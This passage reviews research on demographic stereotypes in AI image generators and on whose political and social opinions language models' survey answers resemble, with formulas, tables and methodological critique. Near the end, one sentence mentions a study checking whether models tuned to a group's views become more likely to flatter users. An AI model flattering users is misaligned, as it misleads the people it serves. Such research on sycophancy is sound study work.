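Here $v(x)$ is the vector for the face, $\bar{v}_g$ is the average for group $g$, and the cosine measures how similar their directions are. They classified the faces as male or female the same way.

By this method, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. All the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female. Most of the generated chefs were white and most of the generated cooks were non-white, which follows the prestige of the two jobs, but more American cooks than chefs identify as white.

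The 99% figure needs care because it compares a program's three-way sorting of faces with people's descriptions of themselves, and a face that looks Latino or Middle Eastern has to go into one of the three groups. The researchers say they were studying how the model represents people, not anyone's true race. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used another classifier, DeepFace, on images from four later versions of Stable Diffusion and got very different proportions. DeepFace labeled only about half the engineers white, and it labeled people in technical jobs Asian more often than people in other jobs. Gupta and Brown used different occupations and prompts, and they checked DeepFace by hand only for gender, so their results don't refute the 99% figure, but it may depend heavily on how the earlier team sorted the faces.

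Asking for images that contradicted a stereotype often failed. Most images for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple hut or broken structure, although a Google image search could find a real photograph of an African man outside an ornate house. Adding "from diverse cultures" made the images of software developers and flight attendants more varied, but it did not help with "terrorist" or "exotic".

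OpenAI had added what it called guardrails to DALL-E, its image model, including filtering and rebalancing the training data. These worked for occupations, where the images showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, but houses still looked more worn when the man beside them was African instead of American. A prompt for a disabled woman leading a meeting produced a picture of her listening to someone else.

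Bianchi and colleagues put striking examples first. They argued that qualitative study suits a new and poorly understood technology, and they cited research suggesting that vivid examples move people to act more than statistics do. They also wanted to offset the attractive pictures that companies select to advertise their models. Striking examples are a reasonable way to show that a problem exists, but a poor way to find out how common it is. The team picked the prompts because they produced stereotypes, and gave no failure rates for the mansion or the meeting. The examples do not justify the team's stronger suggestion that Stable Diffusion is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness.

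### Amplified compared with what?

A model could exaggerate the makeup of the workforce simply by reproducing its training images accurately. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore compared Stable Diffusion's output with the pictures it had learned from. They used the same version of the model as Bianchi and colleagues, and one of their four prompts was the same. For an occupation $o$, they measured amplification as

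$$A_o = |G_o - 50| - |T_o - 50|$$

where $G_o$ and $T_o$ are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. A positive value means that the generated images are further from an even split.

Amplification averaged 12.57 points across the occupations when the team used a random sample of 500 training images whose captions named the job. But captions usually contain more detail than test prompts, and they tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In pictures of mechanics, 68% of captions for women mentioned gender, against 30% for men. Amplification fell to 4.35 points when the team left out captions that mentioned gender and kept those worded most like the prompts, and to 0.68 when they used the captions themselves as prompts.

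Their example of engineers shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Stable Diffusion drew engineers as women 10% of the time. The table shows the same formula applied to three baselines. The workforce figure comes from the labor statistics that Gupta and Brown used.

| Baseline | Women | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| US engineers, 2023 | 16% | 6 points |
| Training images captioned as engineers | 25% | 15 points |
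| Those whose captions do not mention gender | 10% | 0 points |

None of these is the only correct baseline. The last row suggests that the model accurately learned what an engineer looks like when a caption gives no gender. But people often type short prompts without a gender, and the pictures they get are still more male than the profession. Seshadri and colleagues accept that how the images compare with the real world is a separate and useful question. They tested only gender, so their work doesn't address the result about white software developers.

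Later research supports the importance of training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labeled the people in a very large collection of captioned web images and counted how often words such as occupations appeared with pictures of men or women. A straight-line fit to these counts explained about 64% of the variation, across the terms tested, in the gender of people in images from two early versions of Stable Diffusion. This fit does not rule out amplification, since a model that doubled every imbalance would fit a straight line perfectly. The results for race were inconclusive because the data contained too few relevant pictures of people who were not white.

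Some researchers compare images with an even gender split instead of the actual workforce, which can reverse the conclusion. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated eye doctors were men, compared with 73% of those in the United States. Men were therefore slightly underrepresented relative to the profession, but overrepresented relative to an even split. The choice hardly matters for the specialists in *Seeing Is Believing?*, where 82% of the generated doctors were men, compared with 47% of the corresponding workforce in England's National Health Service.

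### Newer image models

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion have not become steadily fairer. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations, and women's share of the images fell below their share of the US workforce by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium. Much of this gap seems to come from a general tendency to draw men rather than from stereotype amplification. Women make up 82% of American social workers, so amplifying the stereotype would have pushed their share toward 100%, but version 2.1 drew women only 22% of the time. In a small test on five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men about two-thirds of the time, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

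Other audits found more familiar stereotypes. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that chief executives and developers were mostly shown as men and nurses and librarians as women, while only teachers came close to an even split. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the commercial generator Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of the 67 occupations, most of them jobs that women mainly do. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used German employment statistics instead of American ones and still found systematic bias across five models, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3.

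When prompts gave no occupation, two commercial image generators produced mostly white faces but differed sharply on gender. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 phrases such as "a person" and "a human being". DeepFace labeled about 96% of the 3,200 faces white. Women made up 94% of the people in Nano Banana's images, while men made up 71% of those in GPT Image 1.5's. Changing "a human being" to "someone" cut GPT Image 1.5's share of men from 99% to 28%, so an audit that uses only one wording can be badly misleading.

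Careful prompting now reduces stereotypes in some models' images. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, controlled prompts made images from SDXL Turbo and Google's Imagen 4 much more diverse. The prompts had little effect on DALL-E 3 and often made Grok-2's images uniform in a new way.

The broadest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), tested 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that named a racial or national group but never mentioned looks. Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian faces had the three lowest scores on all three automated measures of attractiveness. The measures could themselves be biased, but on each one the gap between white and Black faces was larger in generated images than in photographs of real people. Requests for an attractive person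 had produced white features in 2022, and in this audit requests for a white person tended to produce a more attractive face.

Bianchi and colleagues relied on earlier psychology research to argue that such images do harm. Alvero and colleagues tested one kind of harm directly, in a hiring simulation with 570 American adults. After seeing generated faces chosen for their attractiveness, participants rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy and advanced fewer of them to interview, but seeing retouched photographs had no such effect.

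## Whose opinions do language models express?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, regularly asks thousands of people multiple-choice questions about subjects such as guns, marriage and climate change. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus, Ladhak, Lee, Liang and Hashimoto put the same questions to language models and compared the models' answers with those of the people surveyed. They looked at which groups' views a model's answers resemble, whereas Ladhak's studies of names and images had looked at how models portray groups of people.

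The team's data set, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls between 2017 and 2021, with separate answers for 60 demographic groups in the United States. The team tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, which had only been pre-trained, and the developers had tuned the other five on human feedback.

### From answer probabilities to a score

One of the Pew questions asks how much people trust their partner to handle money responsibly, with options from "a great deal" to "not at all". The team showed the model each question with its options labeled A, B, C and so on. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so they read off the probability $p_a$ of each letter $a$ and rescaled these to add up to 1:

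$$D_m(a) = \frac{p_a}{\sum_b p_b}$$

The sum covers every option except refusing to answer, which the researchers analyzed separately. The result is the model's opinion distribution. A human group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who chose each option, with Pew's corrections for sampling.

Rescaling discards the probability of anything other than a listed letter, including refusals to take sides, so even a model that would normally decline is assigned an opinion. On average, the letters received at least 30% of a model's probability, and more in the tuned models. The team took this as a sign that the distributions were not just noise.

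For a single question, the alignment of two distributions is

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2) = 1 - \frac{WD(D_1, D_2)}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other, and moving all the probability along by one option costs 1. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. For a whole set of questions, $Q$, the score is the average over all of them.

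The measure suits ordered answers because it takes into account how far apart the options are. Suppose everyone in a group trusts their partner "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" has a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the group and an alignment of 0.667. A model that puts all its probability on "not at all" has a distance of 3 and an alignment of 0. Many common measures would treat the two models as equally far off because they ignore the order of the options.

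However, models can get the same score for very different reasons, as this made-up question with four options shows.

| | A | B | C | D | Distance from people | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Model that reverses them | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Model certain of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Model that splits evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.833 |

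One model reverses people's preferences and another puts all its probability on their most popular answer, yet both score 0.667. A model that splits its probability evenly among the answers, regardless of the question, scores higher than either.

### Who the models resembled

The team used "representativeness" to mean a model's alignment with the public or with one group. All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

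The table shows representativeness by political ideology for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, OpenAI's most recent tuned model in the study. The last column comes from a check in which the team shuffled the answer options.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
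| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.703 |

Of these groups, text-davinci-003 matched liberals best and very conservative people worst. But davinci matched every group better, including liberals, so text-davinci-003 was liberal only in the sense that it was closer to liberals than to the other groups. It isn't a tuned copy of davinci, so tuning may not explain the whole difference between the two models.

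The low scores are partly due to overconfidence. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%. Real groups are more divided. When the team sharpened each group's answers until almost everyone held the most popular view, the model's answers came close to those of liberals and moderates. The team described the model as almost a caricature of those groups. If they had compared only the top answers, the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats.

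The base models' opinions were closest to those of people who were moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning on human feedback does not always cause this shift. OpenAI had reported that the workers who rated answers for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated. The paper notes the resemblance between these workers and the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models, but does not claim to have found the cause of the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

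They also named people over 65, widowed people and Mormons as groups that all the models represented poorly. The age difference is much clearer in the base models. The smallest, ada, scored 0.828 for people under 30 and 0.800 for those 65 and over, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.700 and 0.698.

### Speaking for a group

A model could be unrepresentative by default and still be able to speak for a group on request. To measure this, which they called steerability, the team used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. They told the model which group to represent in three ways: as its answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend. For each question they kept the prompt $c$ that worked best:

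$$S_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_{c}\ \mathcal{A}(D_m(q; c), D_G(q))$$

Using the best prompt favors the models, because picking it requires already knowing the group's answers. Even so, most models improved only modestly and still represented some groups better than others. With prompting, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans. The model text-davinci-002 was the most even-handed, scoring 0.817 and 0.812.

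The team's third measure, consistency, is the share of topics on which a model best matches the same group as it does overall. Scores ranged from 0.388 to 0.622, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.575. On religion, for instance, it best matched conservatives. Low consistency may be less meaningful than it seems, because groups' scores often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, so a small change can put a different group on top. The team adds that people's own beliefs can be inconsistent too.

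Ladhak and his coauthors do not treat a higher alignment score as necessarily better, because alignment always depends on whose views a model is compared with. No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and matching a group's racist views would be a fault. They think models reflect the opinions of the people involved in making them, rather than having opinions of their own. They offer OpinionQA as a way to find out whom a model misrepresents, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

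The paper's limitations section says that the results apply only to the United States and that polls have their own errors, such as people giving the answer they think is socially acceptable. It also leaves open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers would appear in conversation.

### Can a survey measure a model's views?

When language models answer multiple-choice surveys, they may be responding to the letters that label the answers rather than to the answers themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey and found that all of them were biased in how often they chose whichever answer was labeled "A". When they averaged each model's answers over different orderings of the options to cancel out this bias, the base models split their probability almost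 evenly among the options, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

In the last row of the made-up example, an even split scored 0.833 against people who leaned towards A. It would score a perfect 1 against an evenly divided group, so a model that ignores the questions will seem to represent whichever group is most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA's polls. Moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics gave some of the most evenly spread answers, while people who were over 65 or widowed gave some of the least even. The researchers suggested that the shift towards liberals might also be an artifact.

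This explains the base models' results well, but it is less convincing for text-davinci-003. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, the model's scores fell, but the gap between liberals and very conservative people grew slightly, from 0.060 to 0.069. The model also matched liberals better than moderates and the richest people better than the poorest, the opposite of what evenly spread answers would predict. However, Santurkar's team used one random order per question, so their check differs from averaging over many orders, which would also have cancelled out any answer that changed with its position.

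A later experiment gives better evidence that the score reflects something about the model. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers about music. One copy learned from answers by a conservative, working-class country fan, and another from answers by a progressive listener to pop, indie and hip-hop. On OpinionQA, the original model scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. The country fan's copy reversed the order, scoring 0.619 for Democrats and 0.677 for Republicans. The progressive listener's copy widened the original gap, scoring 0.696 for Democrats and 0.620 for Republicans. The survey respondents were the same each time, so the spread of their answers cannot explain the reversal.

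Question wording and format also make models' opinions hard to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz with 62 propositions, and named OpinionQA as another test in the same multiple-choice format. When the prompt didn't force a choice, all ten models often failed to pick an option, and four never picked one. Small changes to the prompt, such as asking for a "perspective" instead of how the model "perceives" a proposition, greatly changed the results for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same quiz.

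They then asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On about one proposition in three, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version now mostly disagreed. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement, so part of this shift may reflect a general tendency to disagree in free text. Both models stayed in the quiz's left-libertarian quadrant under every rewording of the multiple-choice prompt, so the direction of their lean was more stable than its size. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the tasks people use them for and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested.

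Santurkar's team had also varied the prompts, adding general instructions or a sample question, and the main trends held. But they used only multiple-choice questions, so those checks do not address the objection about free text.

### Beyond the United States

Durmus, working at the AI company Anthropic and without Ladhak, extended the approach to other countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, and tested one of Anthropic's own models. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

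Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards those of people in that country, but sometimes much too far. By default, the model assigned a 0.8% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, it assigned 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians give that answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak that language.

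The Anthropic team also varied how much human-feedback training the model received. To their surprise, this had no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled. The content of the training examples may matter more than their number.

### Training and current models

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, leans liberal on OpinionQA, as text-davinci-003 does. In tests by Graham and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 0.717 for liberals and 0.660 for conservatives before any fine-tuning.

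A controlled experiment shows how training could produce such a lean. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. Three base models were trained on mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's. The models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, a model tended to give that answer on more than 70% of the questions it had trained on. The lean also spread, less strongly, to questions outside the training data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

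When a model already had a lean, fine-tuning it on a balanced set of answers removed the lean. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a common form of human-feedback tuning, left most of the lean in place even when the pairs were balanced. The experiment doesn't show what happened at OpenAI, but it makes an uneven pool of raters a plausible cause.

Tuning also seems to narrow the range of a model's answers while improving its estimates of what people think. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from one of the OpinionQA polls. In one test, the models answered in their own words as if they were survey participants, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. This avoids the problem with lettered options. In the other test, the models estimated the percentage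 of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Answering as participants | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.267 |
| Even split | 0.582 | 0.582 |

When they answered as participants, the tuned models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, much like the caricatures in the 2023 study. The base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size.

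In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had already found that asking for percentages worked fairly well. GPT-4's estimates of a group's answers had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for human guessers. The researchers did not find this very encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing the opposing party's views. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5 stated each group's distribution of answers and scored 92.5 out of 100 for adults under 30 and 92.1 for those 65 and over. Its lowest score was 88.8, for people who had not finished high school.

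Researchers now use OpinionQA to train models as well as to examine them. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains models to give the answers most common in a particular group, then checks whether they have become more likely to flatter the user. This check is in keeping with the original warning against optimizing the score for its own sake. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses other surveys to train models on individuals' known opinions. The trained models generally matched those opinions better, but centrist and right-wing people remained harder to imitate.

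Current models' political leanings look less uniform in tests on more concrete tasks. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire that compares voters' views with those of politicians, and the models' answers generally agreed most with left-wing parties. He then had eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, vote on 48 real Swiss referenda after reading the official summaries. In these votes, most agreed more with centrist parties than with the left. The questionnaire had four answer options and the referenda only two, which may account for some of the change. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time, but it may have learned many of the results in training. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate.

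*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) is closer to everyday use because it examined help with political writing around Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, GPT was neutral or hedged more often, and Grok differed most. Grok leaned against introducing a third legal gender (−0.459), while the other five models favoured it (+0.827 on average). Those five also leaned towards banning burqas in public (+0.537) and allowing the deportation of dual citizens (+0.678), and Grok supported both more strongly.
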